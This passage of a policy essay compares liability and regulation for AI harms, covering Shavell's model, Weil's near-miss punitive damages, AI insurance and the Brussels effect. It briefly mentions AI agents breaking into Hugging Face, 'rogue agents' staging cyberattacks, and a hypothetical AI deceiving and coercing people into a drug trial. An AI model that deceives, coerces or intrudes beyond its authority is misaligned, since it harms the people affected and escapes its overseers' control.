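His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns most of this into mathematics. A firm spends *x* on precautions, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *h*. Society does best when the firm minimises the total of precautions and expected harm:

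*x + p(x) · h*

But the firm has assets of only *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*. Under liability alone, it therefore minimises something smaller:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two formulas are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care; otherwise it takes too little.

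In the model, regulation has a different flaw. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard that suits the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on safety and more dangerous ones too little. The AI Act reduces this problem for frontier models by letting each developer write its own safety framework.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer is considering a safety measure that costs $50 million. The figures for the two cases below are invented.

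| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the accident happens | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Reduction in its probability | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected harm avoided | $100 million | $100 million |
| Most the firm can pay | The full amount | $2 billion |
| Chance that a suit succeeds | 80% | 50% |
| Expected liability avoided | $80 million | $10 million |
| Does the firm act? | Yes | No |

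In case A, the firm spends $50 million to avoid $80 million in expected damages, so the threat of a lawsuit is enough. In case B, spending $50 million would save the firm only 1% of half of $2 billion, or $10 million. The firm therefore does nothing, even though the measure would spare society $100 million in expected harm.

Better courts wouldn't solve case B, because the firm's limited assets are a larger problem than failed suits. Even if every suit succeeded, the firm would save only $20 million. If it could pay the full $10 billion but suits still succeeded only half the time, it would save $50 million and just break even.

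A regulator could require the measure, but it might be wrong about how well the measure works. If the true reduction in case B is 0.2 percentage points, the rule makes the firm spend $50 million to prevent $20 million of expected harm. The rule is worthwhile only if the reduction is more than half a percentage point, and nobody can measure differences that small for a kind of accident that has never happened.

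But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to do nothing. If a regulator thought 1 point and 0.2 points were equally likely, it would expect the measure to prevent $60 million of harm, so the regulator should still require the measure.

The example also assumes that the firm knows its own risks. AI developers know more about their models than the AI Office does, but they may still be unable to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Shavell shows that the shortfall in precautions grows if firms underestimate a danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives reasons to expect AI companies to underestimate their risks, including overconfident founders and a race for market share.

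### Why Americans go to court

Shavell's model treats a lawsuit as a payment that occurs with some probability. The political scientist Robert Kagan studied how the American system works in practice and called it "adversarial legalism", which he defined as policymaking, policy implementation and dispute resolution "by means of lawyer-dominated litigation" (quoted in Kritzer 2004, *American Adversarialism*). In this system, the parties and their lawyers, rather than judges or officials, find the evidence and develop the legal arguments.

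Kagan's explanation is that Americans want the government to protect them from serious harm but don't trust it with concentrated power. They have divided power among Congress, the president, the states and the courts, so several institutions can each block a new programme. People who can't get a law passed sue instead. His explanation fits AI policy well, since state attorneys general are asking judges to settle questions about chatbots that Congress has not settled.

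Different attitudes to AI probably aren't the reason. At the conference summarised by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the political scientist Andreas Jungherr described a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries on military and police use of AI. Germans and Americans gave broadly similar answers. The survey didn't cover chatbots or hiring, but it supports Kagan's emphasis on institutions.

In Kagan's view, the main drawbacks of adversarial legalism are cost and uncertainty. The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Explorer* (2013) says litigation looks like "government on the cheap" because it deals with social problems without visibly enlarging the state. But many people with a good claim can't afford to sue, and companies can't predict what courts will require of them. A research survey by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, adds that courts have little capacity for policy analysis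 and tend to reduce complex social problems to disputes between two parties.

Kritzer accepts that this style of government exists but doubts that it does more harm than good. He also questions Kagan's evidence that it has grown. Kagan wrote that trials were far shorter in 1960, but Kritzer found that the median federal trial lengthened only from one day to two by 2000.

Another reply to Kagan is close to Virkkunen's own argument. In *The Same Only Different*, the legal historian Lawrence Friedman argues that economic and cultural forces common to developed countries push their legal systems in similar directions. This may well be true over several decades, but it doesn't help someone harmed in the meantime under a system that lacks a remedy the other has.

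### Four harms compared

| Harm | What acted first | Who benefits | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a teenager | An Italian regulator against one app, then American lawsuits | Families who settle, and young users of the products that changed | About 13 months from the first major suit to Character.AI's limits for minors |
| Copying of books | American courts | Owners of about 480,000 books | About 13 months from complaint to preliminary approval of the settlement |
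| Unfair hiring decisions | Older discrimination and data-protection laws | Applicants who find out and can prove their case | Years; new rules start in January 2027 in Colorado and December 2027 in the EU |
| A large-scale accident or attack | Rules in advance and government review | Potentially everyone | Before the harm, if they work |

Liability is quite well suited to cases where a chatbot harms a teenager, because the family knows what happened and often has a transcript, and companies such as Google and OpenAI can pay. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, whereas the DSA's extra duties don't apply to ChatGPT until January 2027.

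European regulators have sometimes acted sooner than US plaintiffs. In February 2023, 20 months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app had no working age checks. Lawsuits also do little about milder harm. A teenager who loses sleep or friends because of a chatbot is unlikely to sue, and Shavell points out that victims may not sue over a harm smaller than the cost of going to court, even when a cheap precaution would have prevented it.

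Authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in August 2024 and reached a settlement just over a year later. The Commission sent its first copyright questions under the AI Act only in August 2026. Courts did better here because the loss was financial, the victims were organised and the company had the money to pay.

Authors struggle most to find out what a company copied. The summaries of training data that the AI Act requires could help. Authors in any country can read them, so a European rule may make American lawsuits more effective. Europeans also sue, and in November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics.

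Lawsuits are a weak protection against unfair hiring decisions because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone how it scored other people. Class actions help by combining many small claims, but they are slow. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023, saying its screening tools discriminated against him. A judge didn't let the age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over until May 2025.

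Rules in advance should protect people better than lawsuits after harm, because they can require an employer to tell applicants about the software and a developer to test it. But the EU has postponed its rules, so neither it nor the United States offers much protection yet, and the difference is small in practice.

In a large-scale accident or attack, all the conditions for effective liability may be missing. The damage could exceed the company's assets, and if criminals use a model to write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Compensation is also a poor substitute for preventing mass deaths. The AI Act and the American review of new models at least apply before release. California's suit against OpenAI came four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and a judgment could take years.

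### Charging companies for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil makes the most ambitious case for liability. He accepts that a company can't pay for a catastrophe after it happens, so he proposes that courts make it pay for that risk earlier, when its AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred receives another $20 million in punitive damages. A developer that expects such awards has a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

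This differs from the usual economic case for punitive damages, which is that they make up for the times an offender isn't caught. According to Shavell, if victims recover with probability *q*, courts should multiply damages by 1/*q*. In case A, damages of $1.25 billion would give the firm the right incentive. In case B, the formula gives $20 billion, more than a firm with $2 billion can pay. Weil's approach avoids this problem by charging the firm for the risk while it is still solvent.

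The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss he means. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models touched no customer data and stole nothing, so ordinary damages might be modest. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and for $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed.

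A court using Weil's method would also have to estimate how likely such agents were to cause a catastrophe. If the jury chose 0.01% and a loss of $1 trillion, the punitive damages would be $100 million, but at 0.2% they would be $2 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these probabilities. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem and know less, because a jury decides after seeing how the system failed. He is right about the jury, but the developer has to choose its precautions before the accident, so it must guess both the risk and how high a future jury will estimate it to be.

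Current law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil admits would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The punitive award in his example is also 200 times the ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil notes that legislators could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but they couldn't override a constitutional limit with a statute.

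In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil describes cases that his proposal can't cover. If a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first, there is nothing to sue over beforehand. Liability also does little about election interference, governments' own use of AI, or foreign developers with no assets in the country where people were hurt. The summer's incidents suggest that cyberattacks by rogue agents come with warnings, but there is less reason to expect warnings before a biological attack.

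Weil also favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Under ordinary negligence law, a company needs to take only reasonable precautions, which in practice means established ones. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so society needs developers to invent better methods, and strict liability gives them a financial reason to do so. This is a good argument and also a criticism of regulation, because a regulator can more easily require a known safety measure than an undiscovered one.

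Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the public worse off. Many injured people already have health insurance. If AI companies also insure against the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, the second through higher prices. Strict liability then benefits them only if the gain in safety is worth more than the extra cost. The objection is strongest for everyday injuries and weaker for disasters that ordinary insurance excludes.

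### Whether insurers can fill the gap

Compulsory insurance most directly addresses the problem of companies that can't pay damages. Weil proposes that developers of more dangerous models should have to buy more cover. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself couldn't release its model. Insurers would therefore do some of a regulator's work before anyone is harmed. But the insurance requirement is itself a rule in advance, which removes much of the supposed contrast between lawsuits and rules.

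Insurance could make developers more careful, since an insurer can inspect them, charge the riskier ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But it can also make them careless, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurers are most likely to improve safety for catastrophic risks if the law requires cover and a specialised insurer serves the few major developers. He expects little of this to happen without government action. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research.

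Little insurance is available now compared with the possible harm. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, or 3% of the harm in case B, and specialist AI insurers offer at most $50 million per customer. Trout estimates that the most any company can buy commercially is about $20 billion. Using figures from 2025, he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a bill of that size, that smaller developers probably couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might depend on nervous investors. Both have grown a great deal since, but a trillion-dollar catastrophe would still far exceed what any insurer could cover.

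Insurers have also been asking to exclude AI from business policies, and CSIS reports that state commissioners approved more than 80% of these requests. Insurers want the exclusions mainly because they can't see which models their customers use or how well customers control them. Secrecy about the most capable models makes this worse. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that insurers could only "price uncertainty rather than risk".

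Cyber insurance gives the best evidence of what to expect. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) found that cyber insurers did little to make their customers more secure. The insurers lacked data on attacks and relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. They mostly set prices by a company's revenue or industry, so a firm that improved its security often paid no less. An insurer that inspected its customers more thoroughly risked losing them to a competitor.

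Supporters of compulsory insurance often point to nuclear power. Since 1957, American law has combined private insurance for reactor operators with a limit on their liability. Weil opposes copying this for AI because the limit would remove developers' incentive to prevent the worst accidents. CSIS adds that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, while a fault in a popular AI model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. Insurers can't spread that risk by adding customers who all use the same model.

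### What lawsuits reveal, and how slow regulators are

Lawsuits have an advantage that Shavell's formulas leave out: journalists, legislators and other victims can use the internal documents that come out at trial.

The threat of disclosure can also discourage record-keeping, however. Schwarcz and Wolff found that after cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might obtain the record. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore learn less from its own accidents. Rules in advance can counter this by requiring companies to keep records, as the AI Act does. Many cases also settle before trial, as Garcia's did, and the public may then learn little.

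The other strong argument for lawsuits is that regulators are slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main rules on high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. The states' case against Meta took 34 months from complaint to settlement, or almost five years counting from their investigation in November 2021. By either measure, the courts were faster, although their order binds only Meta.

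Lawsuits are part of the reason American regulators are slow. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State*, Kagan explains that agencies work more slowly because they expect to be sued over their decisions, although the procedures that slow them also protect public values.

Relying on private remedies can also delay public rules. Schwarcz and Wolff think compulsory reporting of cyberattacks could have begun twenty years earlier if American officials had not long assumed that insurers would collect the data. They therefore support California's decision to start with reporting by AI developers instead of greater liability.

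### Using both

Shavell concluded that society usually does best with both rules and lawsuits. The regulator sets a minimum that every firm must meet, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to do more, so the minimum can be lower than it would need to be without lawsuits. But if firms have very few assets or victims rarely sue, lawsuits add nothing and the regulator has to set the full standard itself. Case B is close to this situation.

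The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer add that a company that meets a good safety standard should sometimes face lower damages, or none. They reason that fear of lawsuits can discourage innovation that benefits society more than it benefits the company. This is the best economic argument for a federal AI law that limits lawsuits. But it depends on the standard being good, and nobody yet knows what a good standard is for frontier models.

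The United States has strong courts but few binding rules for frontier models that apply before harm occurs. Europe has such rules but is weaker at compensating victims, who receive nothing when the Commission fines a company. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised directive on defective products covers software, but only for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, says the revised directive keeps the limitations that made the old version "largely ineffective". A European family whose child is harmed by a chatbot may therefore be protected by more rules than an American family but be less likely to receive compensation.

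## Whether other countries copy European rules

Two governments can arrive at similar rules without either copying the other. The EU and California both expect frontier developers to write safety frameworks, but lawmakers in both places had the same few companies and dangers in mind. Virkkunen's remarks in September were about this kind of similarity. The claim that other countries follow Europe needs further evidence, such as a legislator naming the AI Act as a model or a company changing its US products because of an EU rule.

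Delays and exemptions in the AI Act may eventually weaken American rules too if Americans are copying Europe. But if they are responding to their own lawsuits and scandals, they would keep adopting rules even if the EU repealed the Act.

### The Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford described the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper. According to *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she meant the EU's ability to influence rules around the world on its own, through the size of its market. The EU doesn't have to threaten or persuade anyone, because it regulates what companies may sell to Europeans and the companies then apply the same rules elsewhere.

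The effect has two forms. In the first, which scholars call *de facto*, companies apply EU rules everywhere because a single version of a product is simpler to run. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* gives the example of cookie banners, which many websites show to all visitors, not only Europeans. In the second, *de jure*, other governments write similar laws. The usual example is the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. By 2021, three years after it took effect, some 80 countries had laws like it, according to Brookings' *US and EU tech strategy aren’t as aligned as you think*.

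People now use "Brussels effect" for almost any European influence abroad, as Network Law Review points out. They often confuse it with the direct reach of EU law. When OpenAI documents a model because it sells that model in France, it is obeying a law that applies to it, even though its engineers are in San Francisco. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* lists this as a separate kind of Brussels effect. OpenAI's compliance in France doesn't show what it does for customers elsewhere, so it isn't evidence for Bradford's theory.

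### Bradford's five conditions, applied to AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the most detailed early forecast for AI. It adapts Bradford's five conditions and tentatively concludes that both forms of the effect are likely for parts of the AI Act. The paper predates the release of ChatGPT and analyzes a draft of the Act that had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

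The first condition is a large market. Companies will put up with strict rules to reach the EU's 450 million fairly rich consumers, and most big AI suppliers also sell elsewhere, so they can apply those rules abroad. This condition still holds, as the leading American developers have mostly accepted the AI Act and stayed in the EU.

The regulator must also be able to write and enforce workable rules. Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU highly on this, but their rating now looks generous. European standards bodies missed their deadline for the high-risk rules, and in July 2026 the AI Office had 72 people working on compliance and safety.

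Third, the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects, because a company that already meets a tougher American rule doesn't need to change anything to comply with the EU's. The EU's duties on frontier developers are still stricter than any US state's, but Colorado's rules on automated decisions will apply eleven months before the EU's. Before the EU postponed its high-risk rules, Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU’s AI Power Play* that the EU's turn towards deregulation could make it less credible as a setter of norms.

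The fourth condition is that companies can't easily escape the rules. Bradford argued that consumers, unlike investors' money, stay where they are, so a company can't avoid EU consumer rules by moving its headquarters. Siegmann and Anderljung also ask whether customers would keep buying if compliance made products more expensive or worse. The Commission estimated that the draft Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. Nobody can properly check those estimates until companies have to comply.

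Most of the argument about AI depends on the last condition, that separate versions for Europe and the rest of the world would cost too much. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this would be true where a rule affects an early design decision, because the company would then have to maintain two products. They expected a worldwide effect for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and a weaker one for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The relevant rules don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so this part of the forecast is untested.

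Later writers disagree about whether companies will follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both positions. One is that developers can easily limit compliance to Europe, because they can train one model, give European customers the full paperwork and give others the minimum. Under the GDPR, by contrast, companies had to rebuild their data systems and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. The other position is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code in effect follows it everywhere.

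Both seem right, but about different duties. As with American state laws, safeguards for the model itself protect people everywhere, while companies can easily confine notices and age checks to one place. The Brussels effect should therefore be much stronger for the most serious risks than for the treatment of individual users.

### Whether companies apply the rules worldwide

The European Commission's September 2026 list of companies that had signed the full code has 21 names. It includes the large American developers other than Meta and xAI (which signed only the safety chapter) and some smaller firms such as Canada's Cohere. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on it. TechInformed noted that the first list, published in 2025, also had no Chinese companies.

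Companies have reasons besides conviction to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing doesn't commit a company to anything outside Europe, and the Commission's list of signatories doesn't show which companies apply the code worldwide.

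Anthropic and OpenAI have safety frameworks that cover their models wherever the customers are. But both companies published their first versions in 2023, two years before the code existed. Its drafters could draw on what the companies were already doing, so the companies may have influenced the code rather than the other way around. The code might still matter by making it harder for signatories to abandon those practices later. Showing a Brussels effect would require a safeguard that a developer adopted because of the code and then kept for Americans, and no clear public example has emerged.

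The most widely reported evidence is a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of what 2,973 companies say publicly about their use of AI. According to Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, and American companies are the largest national group among them. The underlying numbers are small:

| Step | Share | Approximate number of companies |
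|---|---|---|
| All companies in the data | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Of those, cite the AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Of those, based outside the EU | 47% | 96 |
| Of those, based in the United States | 35% | 34 |

So "nearly half" means about 96 companies, or 3% of the total. Hajdari also writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. That can't be right for all of them, since the same article explains that the Act binds foreign firms whose systems Europeans use. Many of the 34 American companies are probably citing a law that applies to them. The Foundation was more careful, calling the effect "not yet broad-based" and strongest where companies have a market reason to comply.

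*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot makers' privacy policies, found even less. It reports that the companies still use the GDPR's vocabulary, but that only Mistral, which is French, refers to the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because one wouldn't expect a privacy policy to cover adversarial testing or stolen weights, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules. It does show that the AI Act is far from matching the GDPR's influence.

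### Products that companies keep out of Europe

Companies can also respond to European rules by not offering a product in Europe. Apple decided not to launch its new Siri AI features in the EU in 2026. Virkkunen told Axios in June that this was "their own decision" and that "nothing" in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) prevented a launch. The DMA, a competition law for the largest platforms, requires Apple to let competitors' products work with the iPhone.

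When Apple held back an earlier set of AI features from Europe in 2024, it said the DMA's requirements could force it to compromise users' privacy and security. Virkkunen and Apple may both be right. The DMA doesn't ban an AI assistant, but Apple might have to give rival assistants similar access to the phone, and it may prefer not to offer its assistant in Europe on those terms. It's hard to judge from outside whether Apple's security worry is sincere or a cover for protecting its business.

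Similarly, Meta's licences for its open Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that process images don't grant rights to people and companies based in the EU. In 2024 Meta blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

These cases are the reverse of a Brussels effect, because the rest of the world gets the product without the European rule. They show that a company can withhold individual features from Europe, which costs it far less than leaving the market altogether. Bradford's fourth condition is therefore weaker for software than for, say, chemicals or cars. The cases don't show that the AI Act drives companies away, because Apple's dispute is about competition law and Meta's earlier complaints were largely about data protection.

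Between the two extremes, some American firms have redesigned only the services they offer in Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect*. Apple, for example, announced in August a new 5% commission on certain app purchases for the EU alone. But Wallsten (2024), in *The Narrowing U.S.-EU Tech Policy Divide*, says that platforms often apply algorithm changes worldwide after the EU requires them. A company's choice seems to depend on whether the old practice was making money. Apple earns a lot from app fees, so it has a strong reason to keep them where it legally can.

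### Which governments have followed the AI Act

Schwab and colleagues read the laws and guidance on general-purpose AI, as they stood on 30 July 2026, in the EU and nineteen other places that have no frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of all the provisions were legally binding.

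They also found that other countries have taken up the AI Act's category of high-risk uses. None of them has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Other governments have thus mostly borrowed the part of the Act that the EU has postponed, rather than the part it is now enforcing.

Four countries show how much the results vary. Vietnam was not among the twenty.

| Country | Position in 2026 | What resembles the AI Act | What is missing or different |
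|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force since 22 January | Rules for the whole economy, stricter duties for "high-impact" uses, labels on AI-generated content, a compute threshold | No list of banned uses; a threshold of 10²⁶ operations; fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Brazil | Bill passed the Senate in December 2024; not yet law on 30 July | Banned uses, duties for high-risk uses | Payment for copyright holders whose work developers use in training |
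| Japan | Law passed in May 2025 | Very little that is binding | No risk tiers and no fines; relies on guidance and government purchasing |
| Vietnam | Law in force since 1 March | Risk tiers, checks on high-risk systems, labels on AI-generated content | Three tiers; more emphasis on state support for the domestic industry |

South Korea comes closest, with a law that seems to borrow the AI Act's structure but is much weaker. Schwab and colleagues found that only South Korea and the EU legally required AI providers across the economy to assess risks. But Korea's law doesn't name catastrophic risks such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and its maximum fine is so small that a large developer would hardly notice it.

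Brazil's bill would go further by giving developers mandatory duties, but it hasn't passed. For now, the country's binding AI rules come from the courts. One resolution governs how judges use AI, and another covers synthetic material in election campaigns. Virkkunen told Axios that the EU was gaining influence in the region. She was about to sign an agreement in São Paulo, but it covered connectivity and data, so it is a sign of good relations rather than an AI law.

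Chile is the clearest documented case of copying. An expert there told Schwab and colleagues that the government's text was closely modelled on the AI Act, and that academics, businesses and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it either.

Japan deliberately chose not to follow the EU, but a Japanese expert interviewed for the same study said that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The Japanese government also requires testing of the generative AI it buys. Counting only binding laws therefore understates how much Japan regulates, though the EU has had little influence on that regulation.

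Other countries have moved away from the European model. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* named Canada and Brazil as the large economies closest to it, but Canada's AI bill had already died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues didn't expect a new law covering all sectors. Bologa writes in the CEPA article that Switzerland chose to amend its existing laws instead of replicating the AI Act, while Norway is incorporating the Act. Norway isn't much of an example of a country choosing to copy European rules, though, because it belongs to the EU's single market without being an EU member and normally has to adopt the market's rules.

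A country can have good reasons not to copy European rules. A law that needs a large expert regulator may achieve nothing in a country that can't staff one, and even the EU is struggling to do so. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, collect similar criticisms from poorer countries, including that their social norms and economic conditions are different. They also note that most of these countries had no part in writing the rules they are now under pressure to adopt.

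*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) contrasts Bradford's theory with another, in which the AI Act is one experiment among several and governments learn from each other's results instead of converging on the first law. The second theory fits the evidence somewhat better. Korea took some parts of the Act and changed others, and the EU has been learning too. Under the AI Act, codes of practice should take account of international approaches, and the G7 had already agreed a voluntary code for the most advanced AI systems in 2023, under Japan's chairmanship.

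### Whether American states borrowed from Europe

Similar wording can't show whether a law was copied from European rules, because the two could both have drawn on the same earlier source. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The EU's code and California's SB 53 both came later, and both turn that promise into something a government can check.

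If resemblance were evidence of copying, some of it would suggest that California copied Washington rather than the EU. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, not the EU's. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found that SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the AI Act.

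Californians knew what the EU was doing. The EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022, partly to deal with technology companies and Californian officials, and the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned before SB 53 discusses European rules among other examples. This does not show that California copied those rules. Proof would have to come from sponsors' statements, drafts or committee records that credit the AI Act with a particular provision, and such records may exist. Copying between states is much better established, since New York's governor openly replaced her state's text with California's.

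### European politicians who want the American rules

In child safety, there is a documented case of the United States influencing Europe. After Meta agreed to limit teenagers' screen time in the United States, more than 50 members of the European Parliament signed a letter demanding the same for Europeans. "European children are worth no less than American ones," they wrote, as Echikson reports. The members cited the American settlement as the reason for their demand, a kind of link that is missing for SB 53.

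The letter doesn't bind the Commission or Meta. European governments also had their own plans. France's National Assembly had voted in January to ban social media for children under 15. Grobe's *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules* traces the wave of proposals that includes France's to Australia's ban for under-16s, so the idea didn't start in Brussels or Washington.

American judges have also affected what the Commission is prepared to do about Google's advertising business. The Commission had fined Google €2.95 billion. In September 2026 a US judge who had found Google guilty of the same conduct declined to break the business up. Echikson writes that the Commission had been considering its own break-up order until that decision, and that a global auction system would be difficult to split in Europe alone. The American ruling limited what the EU could do in practice,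 despite the size of its market.

### American trade pressure

American governments have used trade threats against European digital policy before. From 2019 the United States investigated European taxes on large technology companies and threatened tariffs on goods such as French wine and Italian cheese. Wallsten describes a 2021 compromise in which the United States suspended the tariffs and the EU delayed its plan for a digital tax. The threats worked at least partly, which may be why the second Trump administration returned to them.

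This time the Trump administration is targeting regulation as well as taxes. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign rules and fines that burden American technology companies, and in August he threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports. Bertuzzi reported that the administration accused the Commission that summer of forcing American firms to sign the AI code. In December the administration denied visas to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and other Europeans involved in efforts against online hate speech and disinformation.

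The dispute intensified again in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The US trade office complained of "massive uncertainty" for American exports, and a House committee has held hearings on what it calls "Anti-American Antitrust", according to Echikson.

American critics say EU rules work like a tariff because they fall mainly on American companies. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) applies this argument to the AI Act. It argues that American firms bear most of the compliance costs and face most of the potential fines because they are the leading suppliers of models and AI systems to Europe, and that this could make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China. The paper is right that the Act affects American firms most, but a rule based on computing power applies to whoever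 trains the largest models, and Mistral has to comply with the same duties. Virkkunen told Grobe that Asian and European companies must follow the rules too, which is a fair reply to the charge of discrimination but not to the complaint about cost.

It is hard to find a case the Commission dropped because of the threats. It opened a formal investigation into Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, about a month after the visa decision. It then fined Google, began enforcing the AI Act and brought ChatGPT under the DSA's stricter duties, all within a few weeks in the summer of 2026.

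The better evidence for American influence is the 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules, since the US government wanted lighter regulation. But European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards weren't ready. The EU postponed rules that affect thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, but not the duties on frontier models, which fall mostly on American companies. If American pressure had been the main cause, one would expect the EU to have postponed the frontier-model duties instead.

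Pressure could still have worked in ways that outsiders can't see, such as by reducing a fine or preventing an investigation. The €890 million fine is only about a quarter of 1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, but nobody can say whether that reflects restraint without knowing how much the Commission would have fined the company had there been less pressure.

Echikson argues that American courts have emboldened European officials to ignore the threats. It is awkward for Washington to call European fines an attack on American business when 47 American states have just obtained a larger sum from Meta. This may explain some of the Commission's confidence in September 2026, but not all of it, because the Commission was already fining Google billions of euros in 2017, years before an American court ruled that the company was an illegal monopolist.
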